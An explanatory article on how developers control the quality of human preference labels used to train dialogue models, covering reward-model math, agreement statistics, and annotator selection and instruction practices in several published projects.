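# Quality control of human preference annotation for training dialogue models

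## How people's choices train a dialogue model, and what quality means

A dialogue model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers written messages in conversation. Developers build one in stages. In the first, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model can then write fluently, but it also reproduces whatever that text contained, including harmful and useless passages. A later stage shifts the model toward responses that people prefer. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on preference annotation. In preference annotation, people called annotators, who are usually paid, compare two or more responses to the same message and record which is better. Quality control is what a developer does to make these records worth training on, including choosing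 and testing annotators, checking what they write, and reviewing their decisions.

### One comparison, from prompt to score

Suppose an annotator types a prompt, the message that the model has to answer: "My landlord has kept my deposit. Write him an angry email." Two responses appear. Response A calls the landlord a thief and states that the law gives him thirty days to repay. Response B is firm and civil, and doesn't mention the law. The annotator, who has read the developer's guidelines for writing prompts and judging responses, picks B. The software stores the prompt and both responses, along with a record of which one the annotator chose, called the label.

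Developers ask for a comparison because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one themselves. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes how the details vary. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. One early design used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while others used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Most teams then discard the extra detail and keep only "chosen" and "rejected". In a longer conversation, the chosen response usually stays on the screen and the annotator replies to it, so one dialogue can yield several comparisons. Lambert also warns against reading too much into a label, since the chosen response is only better than the one beside it and both may be wrong.

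Labels cover only the responses that somebody compared, and the finished model will produce countless others. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

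P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means making this quantity, the ranking loss, small on average over all comparisons:

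loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives the civil email a score of 1.2 and the insulting one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means a predicted probability of 0.69 that an annotator picks the civil email, and the loss is 0.37 if the annotator does. If the annotator clicked on the insulting email instead, the predicted probability of that choice would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training would then push the insulting email's score up, whether the click was a considered judgment or a slip.

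Once the reward model is trained, the dialogue model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the dialogue model to favor responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected responses to train the dialogue model directly, making chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

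The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each response has one score and that disagreement between people is noise around it. If a hundred annotators compare the two emails and seventy pick the civil one, the best-fitting gap between the emails' scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all hundred people were torn or seventy firmly value civility and thirty firmly want the anger that the prompt asked for. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that human preferences violate nearly all the conditions for representing them with a single number. They drift while people are labeling, they depend on how the question is presented, and they can be circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula is still a useful approximation.

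### Where quality can fail

A record like the one about the deposit can have problems in four places: the annotator, the prompt, the instructions and the label. The annotator may be careless, or may know too little tenancy law to tell whether the thirty-day deadline is real. The prompt may be one that no user would ever send, or one of hundreds of variations on the same complaint. The instructions may not specify whether a user's request for an angry tone takes priority over civility. Even if the other three are sound, the label may be wrong because a tired annotator clicked on the wrong response. A check on one of these can easily miss problems in the others. A screening test, for instance, examines the annotator before the work starts, but even an accurate label teaches the model very little if the prompt is worthless.

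Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, count the underlying text and the annotation scheme as part of a dataset's quality, along with the accuracy of its labels. They say the process that produces a dataset should be stable, so that the same case gets the same label in the first week and the last, and reproducible by different people working from the same documents. Its output should be accurate, meaning it follows the guidelines and matches the intended outcome, and free of systematic error.

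Random errors, such as slips of the mouse, fall in both directions and partly cancel out over many labels, but a habit of choosing the longer response skews the labels the same way every time, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Lambert lists a preference for length among the biases that pass from annotators into finished models, along with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user or agree too readily. Sycophancy is hard to deal with because it reflects ordinary human weaknesses that few developers think to cover in their instructions. The person who wrote a prompt may also favor the response that agrees with it. Having someone else label the responses would avoid that, but it would make a live conversation of several turns impractical.

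### What agreement shows

Most comparisons have no known correct answer, so developers often check whether people agree. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people, or a person and a reference answer, choose the same response. It can mislead badly when one kind of answer is much more common than the others.

The table gives two invented outcomes for two annotators who judge the same 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response.

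| | Lopsided batch | Balanced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the longer response | 80 | 40 |
| Only the first annotator chooses the longer | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second annotator chooses the longer | 10 | 10 |
| Both choose the shorter response | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |

In the lopsided batch each annotator picks the longer response 90 times out of 100. Two people who did that without reading a word would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of the pairs, which is 82%. The real pair did slightly worse. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account, and its most familiar form is Cohen's kappa:

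kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa for the lopsided batch is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or −0.11. The balanced batch also has 80% agreement, but its kappa is 0.60.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on how the choices are categorized. Suppose the interface shuffles which response appears on the left, and an analyst records the lopsided batch as "left" and "right" instead of "longer" and "shorter". Each label then appears about half the time, so chance agreement drops to roughly 50% and kappa comes out near 0.60 for the same clicks. The annotators' shared habit of rewarding length no longer shows in the labels, and the agreement it produces looks like shared judgment.

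Krippendorff's alpha is a related but more flexible statistic. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing labels, more than two annotators and graded scales. This suits preference annotation, where annotators rarely all judge every pair. Klaus Krippendorff treated values of 0.8 and above as reliable, and those between 0.667 and 0.8 as fit only for tentative conclusions. Klie and colleagues regard all such thresholds as arbitrary. They discourage reporting the raw agreement rate alone, but they don't treat chance-corrected statistics as proof of quality. High agreement shows that a process is reliable, which is necessary for good labels but not sufficient, because annotators can consistently make the same mistake. Low agreement may come from careless work or from a question on which thoughtful people differ.

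### Whose standard a label has to meet

Telling those two cases apart requires a view of what annotators are meant to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles, each of which needs a different test of quality.

In the extension model, annotators judge cases on behalf of the system's designers, who don't have time to judge them all. A good label is the one the designers would have chosen. The natural way to test annotators is with gold questions, which are tasks mixed into ordinary work that the designers have already answered. An annotator who repeatedly gives different answers is doing the job badly, and the designers may overrule any label they dislike. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this model because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences".

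In the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers do not. This may be a fact such as whether the law sets a thirty-day deadline for returning deposits. In that case, the developer should look for people who know tenancy law, and agreement among them is a good sign because it suggests that they are converging on something real. It may instead be a fact about a community, such as whether most people would find "thief" offensive in a letter to a landlord. For that, the developer needs a pool that resembles the community, or people who know its standards well. High agreement is not a goal here, since the community may be divided, and gold questions from the designers would replace the community's view with their own. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as an instance of the evidence model, because the researchers mostly let annotators interpret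 "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

Under the authority model, annotators' choices carry weight because of who the annotators are. A randomly chosen or representative group acts as a "mini-legislature", in Coyne's term, and the developer has reason to follow its decisions even when it disagrees with them. These decisions have no independent correct answer to be checked against, so only the procedure can be tested, by checking whether the sample represents the public and whether the developer honors the result.

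A natural objection is that annotators have no such authority, because the developer hires them, instructs them and can drop them. Coyne replies that organizations can create bodies that operate at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. The developer would probably have to consent to this, and Coyne concedes that such consent is rarely explicit. The reply shows that the role is possible, but not that working annotators have it.

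How to treat the seventy-to-thirty split over the emails depends on the choice of model. Under extension, the thirty are noise and the majority label is enough. If the question is factual, the majority label is again defensible, by Condorcet's jury theorem: when independent judges are each right more often than not, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one. If the question concerns community standards, the split is the information the developer paid for, and recording only "B wins" discards it. Under authority, majority rule is the usual starting point, but it must be defended as fair, especially where the same minority keeps losing.

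Some of these roles conflict. A developer cannot present annotators as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with the designers. Vague instructions cause a similar but less obvious problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves them guessing whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words or the community's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain the low agreement that many projects report, which is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment to test it.

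Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into parts and applying the model that suits each one. The deadline in the first email is a question of fact, while the insult is a question of community standards. The designers should decide the general tone, since they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. A single click on the civil email combines all three judgments, so no single test can establish whether the click was right. Collecting each part separately would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each part counts, a problem Coyne leaves open.

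### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these roles a company has in mind because, according to Lambert, labs normally keep the instructions private. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered the copy now online. Public preference data are even scarcer. In the textbook, Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the wording in the lecture is "very few". Both cite NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the leading public examples. Contracts with the firms that supply annotators often forbid publication by default. The public also doesn't know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

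The broadest survey of disclosure is an annual index that scores AI companies on 100 indicators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 points, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, and found training data among the most opaque subjects. The two averages are not directly comparable because the team set stricter criteria for several indicators in 2025, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But the page also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which share no information about the data used to build their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

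Three of the indicators directly concern annotation. They cover whether a company discloses its main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions it gives the people who produce that data, and those people's pay, location and protections. A company could get full marks on all three without disclosing its agreement rates or its gold questions.

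## How developers say they choose and qualify annotators

Some developers describe how they chose their annotators in the technical papers that accompany their models, often in an appendix. The usual method is a qualification test that candidates must pass before they do paid production work. Candidates label some examples, and the developer compares their labels with its own.

### What candidates have to do

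The best-known account concerns InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies annotators. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and some touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who could spot harmful responses and who knew what different groups would find offensive.

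OpenAI assessed candidates in four ways. Candidates first marked which texts in a prepared set were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and researchers measured how often the marks matched their own. Next, candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and researchers again measured agreement with their own labels. Candidates then wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, and researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, because OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

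The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on both the flagging and the ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They couldn't score candidates' accounts of their own knowledge in the same way, so they made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results. They then trained the chosen annotators and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Selection still mattered a great deal, because most comparisons had only one annotator's label, with no second label to expose a bad one.

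Meta relied more on fixed pass marks when it chose annotators for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. Candidates took four tests. The first lasted 50 minutes and had three parts, covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two to pass. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and two pieces of writing. To pass, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.

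The third test was closest to preference annotation. Candidates graded and ranked responses in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already answered, and passed if they matched the team on at least 27 (87%). In the last test, they wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff judged whether the results were good enough to use. Meta tested writing because it was hiring for several kinds of data collection, including writing example responses for the model to imitate. Anthropic chose annotators for its 2022 assistant largely by how well they wrote.

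For AlpacaFarm, a 2023 test bed for methods that learn from human feedback, five student researchers labeled the same set of response pairs and kept 25 on which most of them agreed. They gave these pairs to candidates as a test and chose the 16 candidates whose labels agreed most with their own. Because they set no pass mark, the quality of the group depended on who applied. The test responses also came from a model the team had studied earlier in the project, so the differences between paired responses may have been clearer than those in the actual work, or just different.

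Developers can also test candidates on the actual job. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that searched the web and answered questions with references. The researchers gave prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Comparing two answers took about ten minutes, so a trial of that length allows only perhaps twenty comparisons, but a researcher who reads the work can sometimes tell a careless choice from a considered one they disagree with.

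Nakano and colleagues also completed about 100 tasks themselves and had every annotator do the same ones to monitor agreement. At ten minutes each, that takes about 17 hours per person. Few developers would devote that much time to a candidate they might turn away, but it is reasonable for someone who will produce thousands of labels.

A consortium of Polish research institutions built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, with government funding. About 40% of the annotators came from the consortium, and the rest worked for an outside contractor. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues report in *PLLuM* (2025) that 70 people applied for the outside positions. Applicants rated responses on a five-point scale, corrected faulty text, wrote better answers where the model's were inadequate, and gave short reasons for low ratings. The project selected people whose ratings were consistent with reference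 evaluations, who explained themselves clearly and who knew the subject matter.

Everyone then completed a pilot round of 100 samples that experts had already labeled. Coordinators gave each person a report and discussed mistakes with the group. Only those whose agreement with the experts met the project's thresholds could start production work, but Kocoń and colleagues do not state the thresholds in their account of the procedure. Giving feedback before the final decision is sensible, since a good candidate may have misread a guideline. But the agreement score then measures judgment only if it comes from samples the group has not already discussed.

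Developers decide where to recruit annotators before testing them, and the choice varies with the task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives the locations of the annotators behind one of NVIDIA's public preference datasets. India had 19.9% of the coding annotators but only 2.8% of the annotators for general prompts, and China had 12.9% of the multilingual annotators. It is hard to test multilingual annotators by checking whether they agree with the researchers. Researchers who do not read Chinese cannot write the reference answers, so they first have to find an expert they trust, without a test to qualify that person.

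### What a short test can tell

A test score is an estimate from a small sample. Suppose a developer uses 20 comparisons with known answers and sets the pass mark at 15. Let p be the candidate's true agreement, the share of all such comparisons on which the candidate would match the developer. If the items are independent, the chance of passing is the binomial probability of at least 15 matches:

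P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 15 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of 20. The table gives the results for this test, for a test with Meta's numbers, and for a longer test with the same 75% pass mark.

| Test | True agreement 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 15 to pass | 2% | 42% | 80% | 99% |
| 31 items, 27 to pass | under 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 81% |
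| 100 items, 75 to pass | under 0.1% | 16% | 91% | over 99% |

The short test catches most people who click at random, since they match on about half of the items and pass only about one time in fifty, but it is much worse at separating mediocre candidates from good ones. If half of 100 applicants have a true agreement of 70% and the other half 80%, about 21 of the weaker applicants and 40 of the stronger ones pass. About a third of the new team then falls below the developer's intended standard, ten of the stronger applicants have been rejected, and average true agreement has risen only from 75% to 76.6%. A 100-item test would raise the average to about 78.5%, but would take five times the effort.

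The top scorers on a qualification test rank high partly because of luck, so on average they will do worse in production than they did on the test. On a 25-item test, the score of a candidate whose true agreement is 75% has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points from chance alone.

A high pass mark, like the one in Meta's third test, lets in very few weak candidates but also rejects most people whose true agreement is 80%. It is workable only if the test items are clearer than ordinary work, on which even researchers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). If ranking customers' prompts was about as hard, a typical InstructGPT researcher would have scored near or below the 75% cut-off when tested against a colleague's labels.

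Clear items in a qualification test give a reliable score, but they show mainly that a candidate can read and pay attention. Developers have the least trustworthy answers for difficult comparisons, where a good annotator is most useful. The AlpacaFarm team's rule of keeping only pairs with a majority among five researchers makes the answers more trustworthy but leaves fewer difficult comparisons in the test.

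The calculation also uses a single agreement rate for each candidate, but someone may agree with the developer on 90% of the comparisons about recipes and 60% of those about contract law. Twenty questions can't cover many subjects, so the score depends heavily on which subjects the developer picked. Dividing a test into parts, as OpenAI and Meta did, shows more about where a person is strong, but the score for each part is then based on fewer questions.

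### How far the chosen annotators agreed

After selection, the InstructGPT annotators who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as quite high given the complexity of the task. They also hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test. These held-out annotators produced no training data and agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

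The unscreened group agreed more, by nearly five points. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, and it counts against any claim that the screening raised agreement. The screening may still have been useful, because the researchers designed it to find people who noticed harm and understood many different groups, and such people may well disagree more often. The two groups may also have faced different comparisons. Much of the training data paired responses from the same model, which can be hard to tell apart, whereas the held-out group helped to compare InstructGPT with the much weaker GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the gap.

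These are raw agreement rates, which Klie and colleagues advise against reporting alone. If annotators would agree on half the comparisons by chance, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and 77.3% to about 0.55. Both are below the 0.667 that Krippendorff required for even tentative conclusions. This may be as much agreement as anyone can expect on such a subjective task, but "quite high" overstates it.

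On WebGPT's shared tasks, researchers and annotators agreed 74% of the time, and annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, close to InstructGPT's 72.6%. Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person called two answers equally good and the other picked a winner. A different rule for ties would change the WebGPT rates, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

WebGPT's annotators agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. If the researchers were always right, there were no ties, and annotators made mistakes independently, two annotators would both be right on 0.74² of the comparisons and both wrong on 0.26², so they would agree only about 62% of the time. Either the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, or the researchers' answers were about as unreliable as the annotators'. In the second case, annotators and researchers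 would each choose the correct answer about 84% of the time, and a test marked against one researcher's labels would count many correct choices as errors.

### Whether the tests select for the researchers' views

A low score on such a test, like low agreement in general, can come from carelessness or from considered disagreement. In the example of the two emails to the landlord, a candidate who reads both carefully and chooses the insulting one because the user asked for anger loses the same point as someone who picks it without reading either.

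Suppose a developer's instructions determine the answers to 14 of the 20 items in a test, and the other 6 are matters of taste. One candidate answers those 14 correctly but disagrees with the researchers on the other 6, and scores 14. Another gets 3 of the 14 wrong but agrees with the researchers on 5 of the other 6, and scores 16. With a pass mark of 15, the developer hires the second candidate, who followed the instructions less carefully.

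In reply, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI openly say that the model was bound to reflect their preferences because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. They say they aimed to show that the technique could align a model to a specific group of people for a specific purpose, and they do not claim that researchers, annotators or customers are the right people to choose. This is a good answer under Coyne's extension model, where annotators stand in for the designers.

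The reply only justifies rejecting people who depart from the instructions, but the instructions also told annotators to use their own best judgment, and the test penalized anyone whose judgment differed from the researchers'. The test also fit poorly with OpenAI's goal of selecting annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, because the researchers decided which texts were sensitive. A candidate who recognized an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost a point for it. The question about topics and cultural groups and the subjective final choice may have offset this a little, but nobody outside the project can tell by how much.

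AlpacaFarm's researchers have a weaker case for the same reply. They selected annotators who agreed with the researchers' preferences, then told them to choose according to their own judgment and preference. Limiting the test to pairs where a majority of the five researchers preferred the same response reduces this conflict, since many of those pairs probably had an obviously better response. Some conflict remains because five students on the same project may agree on things that other people would dispute.

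The same team later dropped an annotator who agreed with the AI model GPT-4 only about half the time, and deleted that person's labels. Random clicking would produce the same rate, so the decision was probably right. Dropping annotators for disagreeing with GPT-4 would be risky as a general rule, though. The project's simulated annotators, which included GPT-4, preferred the longer response 64% of the time, close to the 62% for people. An annotator who took care not to reward length would agree with such a model less often and so look worse.

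The difficulty is greatest for PLLuM, because its builders wanted the model to capture Polish social norms and the expectations of Polish users as well as obey their own rules. That requires learning the views of the population, yet annotators had to match expert labels before they could contribute. The project also sent every prompt on a controversial topic to annotators at a single institute, NASK, who had extra training in ethics and safety. Kocoń and colleagues give good reasons for this, chiefly to spare outside workers distressing material and to have people with legal and ethical knowledge judge difficult cases. As a result, however, the preferences on questions that divide Poles, such as history and politics, came from a small group with the same employer and training.

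Developers could avoid much of the problem by scoring the two kinds of item separately. Several researchers would label each item independently, and the developer would reject candidates only for mistakes on items that the instructions clearly decide. It could still record candidates' choices on the other items to check whether the group it was about to hire leaned heavily one way. The tests would have to be longer, since the current short ones are already imprecise, and a developer that wants annotators who share its tastes would have no reason to do this.

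### The people who were turned away

To find out whether a qualification test works, a developer would have to give some rejected candidates the same production tasks as the people who passed. It could then train one reward model on each group's labels and see which model better predicts the choices it cares about. None of the five projects' accounts of selection includes such a comparison. Rejected candidates normally produce no labels beyond the test, and a business has little reason to pay for work it expects to be bad. Without the comparison, good labels from a screened group cannot show what the screening contributed, because the same people might have done just as well after annotator training alone.

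InstructGPT's held-out annotators, who never took the screening test, come closest to a control group for it. They preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened annotators did, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. But this doesn't show how people who failed the test would have judged the responses, since many of the held-out annotators would presumably have passed. Most people would also have noticed the difference between the models, since annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time.

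In a second check on their reward models, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time for the group they had not seen and 72.4% for the groups they had. The small drop shows that the annotators were fairly interchangeable. This is partly to be expected if everyone in the experiment had passed the same screening, and the result is weak evidence about the people whom the screening kept out.

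*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of document grading rather than dialogue, is one of the few to report its result with excluded labels restored. A separate team recruited the annotators and handled all contact with them. It could exclude someone only for reasons unrelated to the measures under study, such as failing attention checks or rarely agreeing with other annotators. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews to the other 933 moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Separating the two teams is a good safeguard because those who decide on exclusions cannot use them to improve the result. The near-identical figures are weaker evidence, since 14 reviews are about 1.5% of the total and could hardly have changed the result much.

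Published research across language technology has the same gap. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and described the annotators' expertise for 86.5%. They mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%, and released their guidelines for 34.1%. The extraction was imperfect, but it agreed with expert-checked answers about as well as human readers agreed with one another. The true rates across the field may be lower, because the search favored papers that emphasized human annotation.

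Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that missing details do not prove a step never happened. An author may have trained annotators thoroughly and not reported it. Even so, the omission makes the selection procedure hard to judge. If a paper gives a recruitment source and a claim of expertise, but not the training, the test or the number of people who failed it, readers learn who the annotators were but little about how the developer chose them.

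## How developers check prompts, instructions and reasons

Even a well-qualified annotator can produce a record that is not worth training on. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and both responses say Paris. The label will be close to a coin toss, however carefully the annotator reads them. If one response says Lyon instead, the label will be right, but the reward model has probably already learned to score such errors low. In that case the label adds little, because the ranking loss pushes the scores of the chosen and rejected responses apart with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the reward model's current probability for the annotator's choice. The strength falls from 0.5 when P is 0.5 to 0.05 when P is 0.95.

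If the instructions are unclear, half the annotators may take "the better response" to mean the more polite one, while the other half take it to mean the one that follows the request more closely. Even careful labels will then pull the scores in opposite directions. Some developers therefore check the prompts annotators write, the instructions they follow and the reasons they give, as well as the labels.

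### Checking what annotators write

Anthropic based the quality control for its 2022 assistant on prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

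The company recruited US workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It had also tried the site's general and international workers, but their data looked considerably worse in spot-checks. Researchers then reviewed the conversations of the roughly 20 most prolific annotators, who had produced about 80% of the data, for sophistication and variety. Those who did well joined a list of "select" workers, who regularly received high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers in a shared chat channel. The researchers banned a few people whose data was very poor. They vetted a second group, hired through Upwork, in a similarly light way, and did not require workers in either group to agree with the researchers' labels to stay.

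Bai and colleagues checked annotators by reading their work, which took little effort because 20 people produced four-fifths of the data. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would give about as good a return on its cost as a smaller one that they had checked more intensively. Gold questions, whose correct answers are known in advance, suit a fixed set of tasks, but these annotators made up their conversations as they went along.

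The team tried having annotators review one another's conversations, rating each choice and the conversation as a whole. But annotators who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because sophisticated conversations made it harder to decide between the responses. Overall agreement rates can therefore be misleading. In an invented example, one annotator writes 80% easy prompts, on which reviewers agree with 85% of the choices, and 20% hard ones, on which they agree with 60%. Another writes 20% easy prompts and 80% hard ones, with agreement of 90% and 65%. The second annotator does better on both kinds of prompt but has an overall agreement rate of 70%, against 80% for the first.

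When Anthropic's researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time and called this agreement poor. In WebGPT, researchers and annotators agreed 74% of the time. Sampling error on 320 comparisons is about five percentage points either way, too little to explain the difference. Anthropic's comparisons may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

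The annotators' labels were noisy but still useful for training. The largest reward model learned from them, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, probably in part because some of the annotators' errors were random and partly canceled out in training. The model also chose the better response 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which another group had reported an average human score of 75%.

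### Whether good writers judge well

The spot-checks were based on a conjecture that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges of its responses. That is plausible, since attention and a command of language help with both tasks, but someone can enjoy inventing prompts and then hurry through the responses. Reading the conversations tests the quality of the prompts directly, but it tests the labels only if the conjecture is true.

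The 63% figure is an average over annotators, so it doesn't settle a conjecture about the differences between them. A result in the appendix is more relevant. Bai and colleagues considered using annotators' performance as reviewers as a proxy for their performance as authors, but found that it agreed poorly with their own spot-checks. The two measures should have matched better if good writers were reliably good judges. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because the team's measures of reviewing were noisy.

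A direct test would measure writing and judging separately. Researchers would score each annotator's writing without seeing the labels. All the annotators would then judge the same comparisons, based on prompts that none of them had written. Researchers would check these judgments against answers that several researchers had independently agreed on. If the conjecture is right, annotators with higher writing scores would match those answers more often.

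Twenty annotators would be too few to test whether better writers judge more accurately. With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose annotators' true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between people, and has a correlation of 0.5 with writing skill. If each person judges 100 comparisons, chance adds an error of about 4.6 points to each accuracy score, which lowers the expected correlation to about 0.37. The test would then usually miss a real and fairly strong relationship. With 100 annotators, the threshold falls to about 0.20, and the test would very probably detect the relationship. The group would have to include poor writers, because the conjecture that they judge less accurately is the reason for turning them away.

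### Prompts that developers write themselves

Developers can supply prompts themselves instead of relying on annotators to write them. Meta did this for part of Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had a language model write requests for everyday uses such as editing, travel and career advice. Some were too generic, so the researchers had the model add details. In one example, a request for help with a company culture statement became a request for help with one for a luxury hair salon chain. Professional translators then translated the 1,146 English prompts into the dataset's other languages.

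Annotators labeled these prompts first and then wrote their own. Shared prompts let the researchers see how people differ over the same request, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. But the instructions to the model ruled out politics, health and several other sensitive subjects, so the shared prompts leave out some of the subjects on which people disagree most. Annotators could raise politics and religion in the prompts they wrote themselves.

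A good prompt is of little use if all the responses to it are alike. The researchers used an AI judge to classify the values expressed in responses to everyday prompts. When they drew four responses independently from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values, such as religion and family ties. An annotator who wanted such a response would usually have had no way to show that preference. When the researchers told the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They used this method to produce most of the responses in Community Alignment.

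### Instructions that annotators can apply

Anthropic gave annotators short instructions in a pop-up window and linked to a longer page with examples. The longer page told them to fact-check specific claims and to regard web links "with great suspicion", because the model had no internet access and often invented sites. Yet Bai and colleagues report that annotators often preferred responses with links that did not work, and say they had not expected annotators to do much fact-checking. The instruction was clear, but the process did little to enforce it. A few gold questions with dead links would have shown which annotators were ignoring it.

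Researchers at Peking University gave annotators criteria that were too simple when they built BeaverTails, a dataset about the safety of answers to harmful questions. For the first two weeks, annotators decided whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in one pass (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They disagreed with the researchers about safety so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. The two questions that caused the most trouble were whether a factual error makes an answer harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control or the legalization of marijuana.

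One research team concluded that "harmful or harmless" was too crude and split annotation into two stages. In the first, annotators checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, one at a time, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and called it safe only if it posed no risk of any kind. In the second, they ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The new guidelines also settled the disputed cases. An incorrect fact counted as harmful only if it concerned personal safety, law or morality. A muddled account of what happened on January 6 was therefore safe, but telling someone they could safely eat 4,000 milligrams of salt was not. On contested political subjects, a safe answer stayed neutral and presented both sides.

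Ji and colleagues report that agreement in quality tests rose by about 15%. Over two months, agreement on the batches that reviewers inspected rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. They credit the two-stage design with much of this, and they are probably right that a series of yes-or-no questions is easier to apply than one broad judgment. But they had no comparison group that kept the old criteria, and for part of that time they discussed annotators' questions with the data supplier almost daily. Practice and feedback must account for some of the gain.

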